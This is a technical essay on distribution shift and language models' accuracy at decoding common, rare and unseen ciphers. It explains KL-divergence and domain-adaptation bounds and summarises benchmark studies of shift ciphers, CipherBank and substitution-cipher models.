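The same split with P in place of M fails for an input x that never occurs in training, because P(t | x) is then zero divided by zero. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the average of such a conditional probability over a test distribution with wider support is arbitrary, because any value on the unseen inputs is consistent with P. So for an unseen cipher, there is no fact about how much the right readings changed between training and test. The trained model still gives a reading for every unseen input, but that reading depends on how the model generalises, which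 P doesn't determine.

### Two models and one unseen cipher

Suppose each training input is an English word encoded with a shift cipher, with the size of the shift in front, and the answer is the plaintext. The shift in training is always one or three. For example, the input "3 qrrq" has the answer "noon". The test uses the same words with a shift of five, so "noon" becomes "5 stts".

One model has memorised a table of all the encoded words in training and copies any other input unchanged. Another model has learned the rule and moves each letter back by the stated number. Both have zero training error. On the test, the rule model gets every word right, while the table model gets every word wrong because a shift of five changes every letter.

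The two models have the same training data and the same test, so every quantity that depends only on P and Q is the same for both. This includes the divergence between the inputs, which is infinite, and any other measure of distance between P and Q. D(Q(x)‖M(x)) may not distinguish the models either, since they could agree on the probability of every ciphertext and differ only in how they decode it. The conditional divergence from Q to M does distinguish them, because it is zero for the rule model and large or infinite for the table model.

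The example also works with a finite divergence. Suppose one training example in a billion has a shift of five, and the table model fails to store these. The divergence drops to 20.7 nats, and the table model's training error rises to one in a billion, which is too small to notice. The table model's test error is still 100%, and the other model's is still 0%.

Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks on upright handwritten digits and tested them on rotated ones. At a rotation of 60 degrees, a network with ordinary training got 34.2% of the answers right, while one trained by their own method got 75.5%. The divergence between upright and rotated images was the same for both, although the second network had also seen rotated images without labels during training. The ordinary network's accuracy fell steadily as the angle increased, from 97.5% at 15 degrees to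 22.3% at 75. Error can therefore grow with divergence for one model and one kind of change, even though divergence alone doesn't determine it.

### What the training data cannot settle

The rule model is right only because the test cipher follows the same rule as the training ciphers. If senders moved letters in the opposite direction for shifts above four, the model would fail. A reader could notice the failure if the messages were English words, because the output would look like nonsense, but not if they were random letter codes.

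*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contains a short proof that no learner can avoid this problem. Two rules can give opposite answers on a set of inputs that never occur in training and agree everywhere else. The training data are then the same under both rules, so a learner that sees only those data can't guarantee low error under both.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a stronger version in which the learner also sees test inputs without their answers. For yes-or-no tasks, any classifier's error rates under the two rules add up to one. Any learning method therefore has at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more under at least one of the rules.

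They also show that covariate shift, the assumption that the right reading of each input stays the same, is too weak to prevent this. One of their examples places evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the training data, all labeled 0, and the even-numbered points are the test data, all labeled 1. No point occurs in both sets, so no point changes its label and the assumption holds. Yet a classifier that learns to answer 0 is wrong on every test point. An unseen cipher also satisfies the assumption trivially, because none of its ciphertexts had a reading in training that could have changed.

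### From training frequency to divergence

Few well-known encodings are completely absent from a large training set. Suppose that a fraction w of training documents uses the encoding, and that these documents have the same distribution as the test documents. If R is the distribution of everything else, then

P(z) = w · Q(z) + (1 − w) · R(z) ≥ w · Q(z)

The ratio Q(z)/P(z) is therefore at most 1/w for every document, and so is its average. Taking logarithms gives

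D(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1/w)

This is an equality if no document outside the encoding could be mistaken for one in it. The bound covers the whole document regardless of its length, so the bound per token shrinks as the document gets longer.

| Share of training documents | Largest divergence per document | Per token, over 1,000 tokens | Training error that guarantees at most 10% error on the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
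| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 0.005 nats | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 0.014 nats | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 nats | 0.021 nats | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 nats | 0.028 nats | 1 in 10 trillion |
| None | infinite | infinite | no guarantee |

The last column uses the ratio directly, as in the earlier example with a hundred fonts. A decoder's error on the encoding is at most its overall training error divided by w. An encoding that makes up a billionth of the data could contain all of a model's mistakes without visibly affecting its training error.

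The bound also needs an extra term if the training and test texts differ. If the rot-13 documents in training are mostly jokes and the test documents are logbooks, that term is the divergence between encoded logbooks and encoded jokes. If the training documents contain only ciphertext, the bound covers the divergence over inputs but not the divergence over ciphertext-plaintext pairs.

An ideal model that has learned P exactly can decode a cipher as well as the best possible decoder, even if only one training document in a billion uses it (w = 10⁻⁹). Suppose those documents include the plaintexts, and a ciphertext x can't come from any other kind of document. Then P(x) = w · Q(x) and P(t, x) = w · Q(t, x). Dividing the second by the first cancels w, so P(t | x) = Q(t | x). The input divergence therefore accounts for all 20.7 nats, and the conditional divergence is zero.

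The loss averages 0.02 nats per token, but nearly all of it falls on the first few tokens. The ideal model starts with odds of a billion to one against the cipher. If each token of ciphertext is typically 20 times likelier under the cipher than under anything else, the odds are about even after seven tokens. After ten tokens they are roughly 10,000 to one in favour, and from then on the model predicts almost as well as one given the cipher in advance.

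Very short inputs are therefore a problem even for the ideal model. "Abba" on its own is far more likely to be the pop group than the word "noon" in rot-13, so a model that has learned P correctly will read it as the group, which is wrong if the test is entirely in rot-13.

### Why real models do worse than the ideal

A real model learns from a finite sample of P. If one document in a billion uses the cipher, a collection of ten billion documents has about ten examples, and a smaller collection may well have none.

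Training also puts very little pressure on the model to learn those ten examples. It reduces the average log loss over all documents, in which the cipher has a weight of w. Suppose a model cannot decode the cipher and loses an extra 3 nats per token, or 3,000 nats over a 1,000-token document. With w at one in a billion, this raises the average loss by 0.000003 nats per document. A model with limited capacity and training time can lower its average loss more through almost any small improvement on common text. Training minimises D(P‖M), which can be tiny while D(Q‖M) is thousands of nats. The model therefore underfits rare data, and the bound ln(1/w) doesn't account for this because it describes P, not M.

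One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by Q/P. The weight is a billion for documents in the cipher and zero for all others, so the model would in effect train on ten documents. Kouw and Loog describe an error bound for this method that depends on the Rényi divergence, which is related to KL but gives more weight to large ratios. For an encoding with share w, the divergence contributes a factor of √(1/w), while the rest of the bound shrinks roughly as the number of examples to the power of −3/8. Keeping the same guarantee therefore takes about w^(−4/3) times as many training examples, which is a trillion times as many for one document in a billion. If the encoding is absent from training, the Rényi divergence is infinite and the bound doesn't apply.

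A model can also learn to decode an encoding that never appears in its training data. The rule model decodes a cipher with w = 0 because it learned the rule from examples of other shifts.

### Limiting the divergence to what a model class can detect

Researchers in domain adaptation, which studies how models trained on one distribution perform on another, have looked for measures that are less strict than total variation. The best-known result is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

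test error ≤ training error + ½d + λ

Both new quantities, d and λ, depend on H, the set of decoders the learner can choose from. Any two decoders in H disagree with each other at some rate on training inputs and at some rate on test inputs. The quantity d is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair, so ½d is never more than the total variation. λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any decoder in H can achieve.

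The proof compares the trained decoder h with h*, the decoder that achieves λ. On the test data, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the test data than on the training data, where they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong.

Ben-David and colleagues assume yes-or-no answers, but these steps work for any number of possible answers, so they apply to the shift cipher. The rule model makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is zero if H contains it. If H also contains the table model, the two models give the same answer on every training input and different answers on every test input, so ½d is 1 and the bound allows any error.

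A smaller class can make the bound useful again. Let H contain only 26 decoders, each of which moves letters back by c times the stated shift, with c running from 0 to 25. Any two of them disagree on every word, whether the shift is one, three or five, so d is zero. λ is also zero, so the test error can't exceed the training error, even though D(Q‖P) is still infinite and the total variation is 1. The bound works because any decoder in this class that fits the training data also decodes the new cipher correctly.

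A large language model can represent both the table and the rule, so its class is the unhelpful kind. A better guarantee would require showing that training favours rules over tables, which the bound doesn't take into account. The omitted sampling term is also a problem. It requires H to have a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and a billion unlabelled examples from each distribution, this term alone is about 0.83.

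*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) gives a bound for a set of classifiers that vote on yes-or-no questions, with a separate term for test data outside the training support. That term is at most the probability that a test example lies outside the support, which is 1 for an unseen cipher. The bound also uses the classifiers' disagreement on the test data, which can be measured without knowing the answers. If two decoders give different readings, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. This gives a lower limit on the error even for an unseen cipher, but not an upper one, since two decoders can make the same mistake.

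### Transfer bounds with KL divergence

Wu, Manton and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning*, bound the expected gap between a model's test loss and the loss it achieved on its training examples. For a loss between 0 and 1 and no training data from the test distribution, the gap is at most the average over training examples of

√( ( I + D(P‖Q) ) / 2 )

where I is the mutual information between the trained model and the example, a measure of how much the model depends on it. With a good learning method, I shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The divergence doesn't shrink, which leaves an expression like Pinsker's inequality.

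The divergence here is D(P‖Q), the opposite direction from the one used so far. It is finite only if everything that can occur in training can also occur in the test. Plain English occurs in training, so the divergence is infinite when the test consists entirely of a cipher, whether that cipher is unseen or common.

Wu and colleagues point out another weakness that directly affects decoding: when each input has exactly one right answer, the divergence is infinite if the training and test rules differ on inputs that occur in training. They also give a bound that uses total variation, which is always finite, but for an unseen cipher total variation is 1 and the bound again allows any error. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning* (2022), Wu, Manton and colleagues add a bound that uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability must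 move to turn one distribution into the other, so it can be small even when the supports don't overlap.

Chen and Xia handle the undefined conditional divergence similarly. They match test inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and measure both the distance between the inputs and the difference between their correct answers. Their bound assumes that the model's output changes gradually with its input. This is plausible for a font that differs slightly from a familiar one, but not for a shift cipher. With random letter codes, "3 stts" stands for "pqqp" and "5 stts" stands for "noon". Changing the digit changes all four letters of the answer, and would change every letter of a longer message. The bound is therefore loose even for the rule model, which makes no errors. Measuring the difference between answers also requires the correct plaintexts for some test data.

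The bound by Nguyen and colleagues uses D(Q‖P), the direction that suits a rare encoding. It assumes that the loss is capped and that the training and test distributions have the same support, and the second assumption rules out an unseen cipher. Their method, KL-guided domain adaptation, trains a network so that its internal representations of training and test inputs have similar distributions. They prove that the conditional divergence is no larger for the representations than for the original inputs, as long as the representations keep all the information relevant to the training answers and Q/P has an upper limit. That limit is 1/w for a cipher with share w in training, but there is no limit for an unseen cipher, and the conditional divergence for the original inputs is undefined.

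Matching the representations can also produce the wrong decoder. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with points in a square. The training points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, the test points lie in the other two, and the task is to predict whether a point is in the upper half. A model that uses only height classifies every point correctly. A model that uses only whether a point is on the left also fits the training data perfectly, but it gets every test point wrong. The coordinate each model uses has the same distribution in training and test, so the divergence between the representations is zero for both models. The training data and the unlabelled test points aren't enough to tell which model is right.

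## Ciphers whose rule the model knows or is told

When the decoder knows a cipher's rule, the Bayes error is zero, so every mistake is due to the decoder. Language models made many such mistakes in 2023 and 2024, and made more when the cipher was rare or the plaintext was improbable. Both effects follow from a simple account of decoding.

### Fit and plausibility

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model gives to a plaintext t after seeing the ciphertext x is proportional to the product of two factors:

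M(t | x) ∝ M(x | t) · M(t)

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well t fits the ciphertext, given what the model has learned about the cipher. The second, the prior, is how probable t is as a piece of text. This is called a noisy-channel problem because the same formula describes working out what someone said over a bad telephone line.

When the cipher's rule is known, a perfect estimate of the likelihood rules out every plaintext but the correct one, so the prior has no effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Embers of Autoregression* that a language model's estimate is unlikely to be perfect. The model then gives several plaintexts a likelihood above zero, and the prior influences which one it outputs.

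Suppose the model gives the correct cipher letter for each plaintext letter a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other 25. Changing one letter of the true plaintext then lowers its likelihood by a factor of 25(1 − ε)/ε, which is about 2,500 for ε = 1% and 100 for ε = 20%. If the true plaintext is "The ship leaves at moon" and the prior makes "noon" 1,000 times more likely than "moon" there, the model decodes the sentence correctly when ε is 1% but writes "noon" when ε is 20%.

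Errors should therefore be more common on rare ciphers, because the model has fewer examples to learn from and ε should be larger. They should also be more common when the plaintext is improbable, and the wrong answers should be probable texts that resemble the right one. The two effects should reinforce each other, since the prior has little influence when ε is close to zero. If the model has learned nothing about a cipher, every plaintext fits equally well, and the output should be some probable text unrelated to the input.

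McCoy and colleagues expect language models' errors to look as if the models computed these two factors, but they don't claim that the models do.

### Common and rare shifts

McCoy and colleagues tested the first prediction with shift ciphers, which are decoded by the same procedure whatever the shift. They encoded 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, with every shift from 1 to 25. The prompt named the shift and showed one example sentence with its encoding. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, had to give the plaintext without any reasoning steps.

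To estimate how often each shift occurs in training data, they searched C4, a large collection of web text, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13", then sorted the results by hand to remove false hits such as a gene called ROT2. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift, because people use it on message boards to hide spoilers. The next two most common were rot-1 and rot-3, the shift Julius Caesar used. Rot-13 occurred about 60 times as often as rot-2 and more than 100 times as often as rot-12.

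These figures count documents that mention a shift, whether or not they contain any encoded text. McCoy and colleagues tried searching for encoded words, but got too many false matches. For example, "stop" moved back by one letter is "rsno", which is also the abbreviation of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. The estimate also assumes that C4 resembles OpenAI's training data, which is secret.

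| Shift | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 0% | 76% |
| 13 | 21% | 51% |
| All others | 0% | below 3% |

GPT-4 could decode the three most common shifts and almost no others. The amount of counting can't explain this, since rot-2 takes less counting than rot-3 or rot-13. Trouble with spelling can't explain it either, because GPT-4 correctly spelled out 99.9% of 1,000 words it receives as single tokens.

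Accuracy also falls steeply for such a modest change in divergence. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on rot-13 but 2% on rot-2, which is 60 times rarer. Under the bound ln(1/w), that difference in rarity raises the largest possible divergence by ln 60, or about 4 nats for a whole document.

In one exception, GPT-4 did worse on rot-13 than on rot-1 and rot-3, even though rot-13 is much more common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have a different mix of documents from C4, which could matter because rot-13 appears mostly on forums, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers. Alternatively, the model may learn more from explanations than from forum spoilers, because explanations usually show the ciphertext next to its solution.

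Rarity also matters less when an encoding is easy to undo. Pig Latin moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, another large text collection, McCoy and colleagues found 68 documents or passages that used "-way" for this and only 8 that used "-hay". GPT-4's accuracy at writing Pig Latin rose with the frequency of the variant, from 23% to 42%. When GPT-4 read Pig Latin, the variant made no significant difference, probably because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

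### Improbable plaintexts

To test the second prediction, McCoy and colleagues kept the cipher at rot-13 and changed the plaintexts. They made the news sentences less probable by swapping in unexpected words of the same length, so that people "building a bridge" became dogs "climbing a jungle". They then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less probable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

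GPT-2, an older model used to measure how unusual the inputs were, assigned about equally low probabilities to the ciphertexts in these sets. That measure alone would therefore predict the same error rate on all of them.

McCoy and colleagues also replaced one word in each original sentence with a similar but unlikely one. In one question about whether people were building a bridge of their "owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both models gave the likely word more often than the correct one.

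GPT-4's mistakes in rot-13 were usually small, averaging 3.4 character edits from the correct sentence. In rot-10, they averaged 68.4 edits. Many of the wrong answers in rot-10 were famous quotations. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The noisy-channel account predicts this kind of error for a cipher that the model has hardly learned.

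Some errors in rot-2 had another source. GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", which is rarer in ordinary text, but ciphers had just come up in the prompt. This is consistent with the account if the prior depends on the whole prompt and not only on general English.

### Decoding one letter at a time

GPT-4 had to answer immediately in these tests. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B at all 25 shifts and let them write out their reasoning first, decoding each letter on a separate line before giving the whole word. The test strings had seven letters and two tokens each, and were sorted from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

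Writing out the steps raised GPT-4's average accuracy to 32%, from zero at most shifts. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the pattern of errors with what different ways of decoding would produce:

- A model that follows the rule exactly would always be right.
- A model that counts through the alphabet and sometimes slips would do worse at larger shifts.
- A model that has memorised familiar ciphers would do best at 13.
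- A model that leans on the prior would do better on common words.

The results combined the last three. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then rose again towards 25. The rise makes sense if GPT-4 can count in both directions, since decoding rot-25 only requires moving each letter forward by one. GPT-4 sometimes mixed up the directions. In rot-22, for instance, it should move 22 letters back or four forward, but it often moved four back. Accuracy also spiked at 13, the shift that requires the most counting. A statistical model of GPT-4's answers confirmed that the frequency of the shift, the number of counting steps and the probability of the plaintext each had a separate effect. The other two models showed similar trends.

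The written steps make it possible to see where the prior comes in. This table gives the number of correct results out of 100 words for GPT-4:

| Cipher and plaintext | Letters correct in the written steps | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, common words | 26 | 53 |
| Rot-13, common words | 16 | 70 |
| Rot-4, nonsense | 21 | 8 |
| Rot-13, nonsense | 16 | 26 |

With common words, GPT-4 often corrected its own mistakes. In rot-13, its steps spelled the right word only 16 times, but its final answer was right 70 times. With nonsense strings in rot-4, the prior introduced errors. GPT-4's steps spelled the right string 21 times, but its final answer was different in 14 of those cases.

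Rot-13 also had an advantage that the written steps can't explain, because those steps were less accurate in rot-13 than in rot-4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that in rot-13, GPT-4 could recall the answer directly from memory when its written steps had gone wrong.

The prior matters even more for longer texts. If letter errors are independent, a model that gets 26 out of 100 seven-letter words right decodes about 82% of letters correctly. It would then decode a 50-letter sentence perfectly about once in 15,000 attempts. A model this unreliable on individual letters can decode sentences only if it corrects most of its mistakes by guessing the likely text.

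Prabhakar and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same task with numbers in place of letters. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, so the arithmetic was not the problem. When they asked it to work through the letters silently and write an asterisk for each, accuracy fell back to about the level of answering immediately, so GPT-4 needed to write out the decoded letters to use them.

### More reasoning in o1

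In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 several of the earlier tests. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92% of the most probable plaintexts and 47% of the least probable. It did much better than GPT-4 overall, but plaintext probability still affected its accuracy.

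The effect of cipher frequency was harder to find. On probable plaintexts, o1 did about equally well in rot-12 and rot-13, but it got nearly everything right, so the test may have been too easy to show a difference. On less probable plaintexts, o1 did better in rot-13 than in rot-12. The two effects should combine this way under the noisy-channel account, because a slightly worse grasp of the cipher causes errors only when the prior favours a wrong answer.

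OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 used far more tokens on the rarer shift cipher than on the common one, though its accuracy on the two was nearly identical. It also used more tokens on improbable plaintexts. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the rare cipher had become as easy as the common one.

But token use differed much in only two of the five pairs of common and rare tasks that McCoy and colleagues compared. One was the shift ciphers, and the other was forming acronyms from the first letters of words (common) or the second letters (rare).

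### Knowing a rule without applying it

By the end of 2024, models could usually state the rule of a simple cipher. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) shows that knowing the rule could be of little help. The test uses shift ciphers because anyone can generate new texts for them, so a model can't score well by having seen the test items in training. Half of the texts are English words and half are random letters.

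Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write out a table of letter substitutions and then the decoded or encoded text. Nearly all of its tables were correct, but only 10% of its answers on English words were right with a shift of six, and 2% with a shift of nine. GPT-4o also wrote programs for the task, and these all gave correct results when run, though the answers it wrote itself were often wrong.

GPT-4o did best when the prompt left it free to answer as it liked. It then spelled out the letters one by one when decoding, with these results on 25 texts of each kind:

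| Shift | English words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

The advantage of the familiar shift appears only with English words. Musawi and Lu conclude that GPT-4o had memorised how particular words look in rot-3, such as "wkh" for "the", and had not learned that shift any better than the others. But the evidence is mixed. In tests by Prabhakar and colleagues, GPT-4 decoded nonsense better in rot-13 than in rot-4. The table above also has only 25 texts per cell, which could be too few to show a moderate difference.

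Simple instructions can narrow the accuracy gap between common and less common shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method for generating instructions automatically on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and other older models. The instructions helped most at the less common shifts, possibly because they told the model what to do when it counts past the end of the alphabet. In rot-10, however, they improved Llama's accuracy but lowered GPT-4o's.

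*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of ciphers. The researchers encrypted 262 short texts about subjects such as passports and salaries in nine ways. They gave each model three solved examples without naming the cipher, and scored the answers by exact match. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 18 models on six of the ciphers.

| Cipher | GPT-4o (Nov. 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
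|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 26% | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| Atbash (alphabet reversed) | 7% | 75% | 59% | 79% |
| Polybius (letters as grid positions) | 0.1% | 73% | 44% | 79% |
| Vigenère (shift varies with a keyword) | 0.8% | 2% | 0.4% | 7% |
| Text written backwards | 15% | 64% | 11% | 15% |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 32% |

Neither the frequency of a cipher nor the simplicity of its rule explains this ranking. Reversing a text is about as simple as an encoding can be, but o1 decoded five times as many Polybius texts as reversed ones. Li and colleagues found that the reasoning models made many errors on easy ciphers, which they seemed to overanalyse.

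Some of the errors came from failing to identify the cipher. When Li and colleagues named the algorithm in the prompt, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 14 for o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, but only 5 for Claude. So R1 had often failed to identify the cipher, while Claude mainly had trouble applying the rule or finding the key.

CipherBank also confirms, on a different kind of text, that plaintext probability affects accuracy. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable plaintexts, Claude's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%.

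Before the noise was added, the models had often replaced words with synonyms. Misjudging single letters would not explain this, since synonyms are rarely spelled alike. It seems more likely that the models inferred the meaning of a passage from the parts they had decoded and filled in the rest in their own words. For someone reading names or passport numbers, such an error is worse than a garbled word because it looks correct.

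Longer texts were harder for most models. When the average length rose from 70 to 182 characters, o1's accuracy fell from 48% to 34%, but Claude's fell only from 49% to 48%. If Claude had a constant chance of error at each character, its accuracy would have fallen much more. It probably failed to decode some messages at all and made few mistakes in the rest.

### Writing in a cipher

Gross and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from plaintext to cipher. They asked models to translate fifteen common English words into ten ciphers, or to find a word from its definition and then encode it. Each cipher had 30 prompts with two or three examples, and they told the models not to think first.

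GPT-5 scored 30 out of 30 on nine ciphers, including Atbash, Vigenère and Morse code, and 29 on Pig Latin. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored zero on seven of the ten, including rot-13 and rot-3. Its best score was 12 out of 30, on Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits that look similar. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, scored 16 on Base64, a standard way of storing data as text, but zero on rot-13.

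These scores measure encoding, so they don't translate directly into decoding errors. The model's prior doesn't help it encode a word, because the output is a string it has rarely seen, such as "jngre", whereas decoding that string produces the common word "water". Musawi and Lu found that, with a shift of six, GPT-4o decoded 80% of English texts correctly but encoded none correctly. GPT-5's near-perfect scores at encoding, the harder direction, are therefore good evidence that it can decode short, common words in these ciphers, but weaker evidence that it can decode long or improbable texts.

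Gross and colleagues also examined the three small models with the logit lens, which shows the token a model would output if it stopped at a given intermediate layer. When a model decoded a word correctly, the whole English word appeared at once, with no sign of letter-by-letter translation. When a model encoded a word, the English word usually appeared first. For example, when Llama turned "water" into "w4t3r", the English word appeared at around layers 22 to 24 of 32, began to break into pieces at layer 28, and became cipher characters only in the last two layers. Gemma's Base64 encoding was an exception, as the encoded characters appeared without the English word first.

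This fits the idea that models memorise how whole words look in a familiar cipher. But Gross and colleagues applied the logit lens only to prompts the models had answered correctly, and every word was common and formed a single token. It's unclear whether a model would process a rare name the same way.

Gross and colleagues computed the difference between a model's activations for encoded and plain text, then added that difference to the model's activations to push the model towards a particular cipher. When they pushed Llama 3.2 3B towards rot-7 or rot-21, it often answered in rot-13 instead, and sometimes in rot-3, which are both more familiar ciphers.

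### Current models and the cost of rarity

Frontier models in 2026 read common ciphers without difficulty. In April, *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) tested several of them with a short rot-13 message asking them to reply with a certain name. Even the versions that answer without extended reasoning understood it. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 gave no answer because a safety filter paused the chat, so the test didn't measure its ability to decode. The test was informal and used a single, fairly predictable message in the most common shift cipher, conditions under which GPT-4 had already done well.

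Research on the strongest models has moved on to much harder problems. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether they can break block ciphers, which scramble data in several rounds under a secret key. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised one cipher, FEAL-4, from its source code and recalled that a known attack breaks it. Claude Mythos 5 named the specific weakness before writing any code. GPT-5.5 relied less on the literature and searched more widely for an attack. A model that can break FEAL-4 by writing programs can also undo a shift of two that way.

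Rare ciphers are not much harder than common ones for a model that knows the rule and can use code. Programs for rot-12 and rot-13 differ by only one number, and Musawi and Lu found that the programs GPT-4o wrote worked at every shift they tested.

When a model decodes in text, a cipher's frequency now seems to affect the amount of reasoning more than accuracy. The best evidence is still o1, which had similar accuracy on the common and rare ciphers but reasoned longer on the rarer one. GPT-5's results don't show whether later models still have this effect, because its scores were at or near the maximum on both kinds of cipher, and a reasoning model told not to think may still use hidden reasoning. A better test would compare the number of tokens at equal accuracy, or use improbable plaintexts that keep accuracy well below 100%.

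The extra reasoning can cause errors when the number of tokens is limited. Musawi and Lu saw this with QwQ-32B, an open model with visible reasoning. When it decoded random letters, it frequently flagged its results as possibly wrong because they weren't English, and it ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 flagged a correctly decoded nonsense text for the same reason, but it had enough tokens to finish and gave the right answer.

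## Ciphers whose key must be inferred from the text

A reader who isn't given the key to a cipher has to infer it from the ciphertext. Longer texts make this easier, because a wrong key is unlikely to turn a long ciphertext into sensible English. But KL divergence adds up along a text, so it never falls as the text gets longer. Decoding error can therefore fall while divergence rises.

### How text rules out keys

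Suppose a sender uses a shift cipher and picks the shift at random. The ciphertext "qrrq" decodes to "noon" if the shift is 3, "deed" if it is 13, and "abba" if it is 16. Other shifts give strings such as "pqqp", which hardly ever occur in English. If "noon" is four times as common as "deed" in the sender's messages and nothing else is plausible, the best guess is "noon" and the Bayes error is 20%. Adding one word to the message removes the ambiguity, since "dw qrrq" decodes to "at noon" with a shift of 3, but to "qj deed" with 13 and "ng abba" with 16.

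Bayes' rule gives the probability of each key k once the reader has seen the text x. Statisticians call this the posterior:

Q(k | x) ∝ Q(k) · Q(tₖ)

Here Q(k) is the prior probability of key k, and tₖ is the plaintext that key k produces from x. Each new letter multiplies a key's score by the probability of the next decoded letter. A wrong key soon produces an absurd sequence, so its score becomes negligible compared with that of the right key, which keeps producing ordinary English. The best decoder adds up the posterior probabilities of all keys that give the same plaintext, then picks the plaintext with the highest total.

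A substitution cipher can use any one-to-one table of letters, so it has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. A short encrypted text reveals little beyond its pattern of repeated letters, so "qrrq" could be "peep", "toot" or "sees".

### The unicity distance

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much ciphertext it takes before only one key is likely to remain. This length is the unicity distance. For a substitution cipher on English text, the estimate goes as follows:

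1. Choosing one of 26! keys takes log₂ 26!, or about 88 bits.
2. A letter would carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits if all letters were equally likely. English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, because much of it is predictable. The difference of 3.2 bits is its redundancy.
3. Of the 2^(4.7n) possible strings of n letters, only about 2^(1.5n) are plausible English. A wrong key therefore produces plausible English with a probability of about 2^(−3.2n).
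4. The expected number of wrong keys that produce plausible English is 2^(88 − 3.2n). It falls to one at n = 88/3.2, or about 28 letters.

With 20 letters of ciphertext, about 17 million wrong keys still give plausible text, but with 40 letters the chance that any wrong key does is about one in a trillion.

The estimate is rough. It counts keys separately even if they differ only in letters that don't appear in the text and so decode it identically. The 3.2 bits also describe long texts, and single words are less redundant. For a shift cipher, the formula gives a unicity distance of 1.5 letters, but the four-letter ciphertext "qrrq" is still ambiguous. Random letters have no redundancy, so no amount of ciphertext reveals their key.

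The unicity distance also does not measure how hard the key is to find. A computer that checked a billion keys per second would need about 13 billion years to try them all.

### Models trained on random keys

Neural networks can learn to find the key without trying every possible key. Shen and Smith (2025) trained *ALICE*, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), on 500,000 English quotations. They encrypted each training example with a random substitution cipher, left spaces and punctuation in place, and never showed the model the key. ALICE has 85 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

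ALICE made far fewer errors on longer texts. It often made five or more errors in texts under 30 characters. At about 75 characters, more than 90% of texts had at most one error, and at about 150, roughly 95% had none. Shen and Smith connect the errors on short texts to the unicity distance. The match is only approximate, because their lengths include spaces and punctuation. Visible word boundaries should also let a perfect reader decode a text shorter than the formula requires, so some of ALICE's errors on short texts may be due to the model rather than to a lack of text. Earlier models certainly made such errors, since the best of them got 7.7% of characters wrong on texts under 128 characters, compared with 1.1% for ALICE.

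Shen and Smith also varied the number of different keys in training from 10 to 10,000, while keeping the number of training examples the same, and tested every model on new keys. The model trained on 1,000 keys failed to generalise, while the one trained on 1,500 accurately decoded text enciphered with new keys, although 1,500 is only about 4 in 10²⁴ of all possible keys.

The two ALICE models are a real counterpart to the table model and rule model in the earlier example. The divergence was infinite for both, yet only one could decode the new keys. Training error did not predict success on new keys either. The models trained on fewer keys had lower training error, probably because they could memorise the keys.

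Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, built a model for which every text is a cipher. Language models normally represent each token by a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. Huang and colleagues instead gave each character a new random embedding in every training text. The embeddings show where a character recurs within a text, but not which character it is. The model therefore gives "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability.

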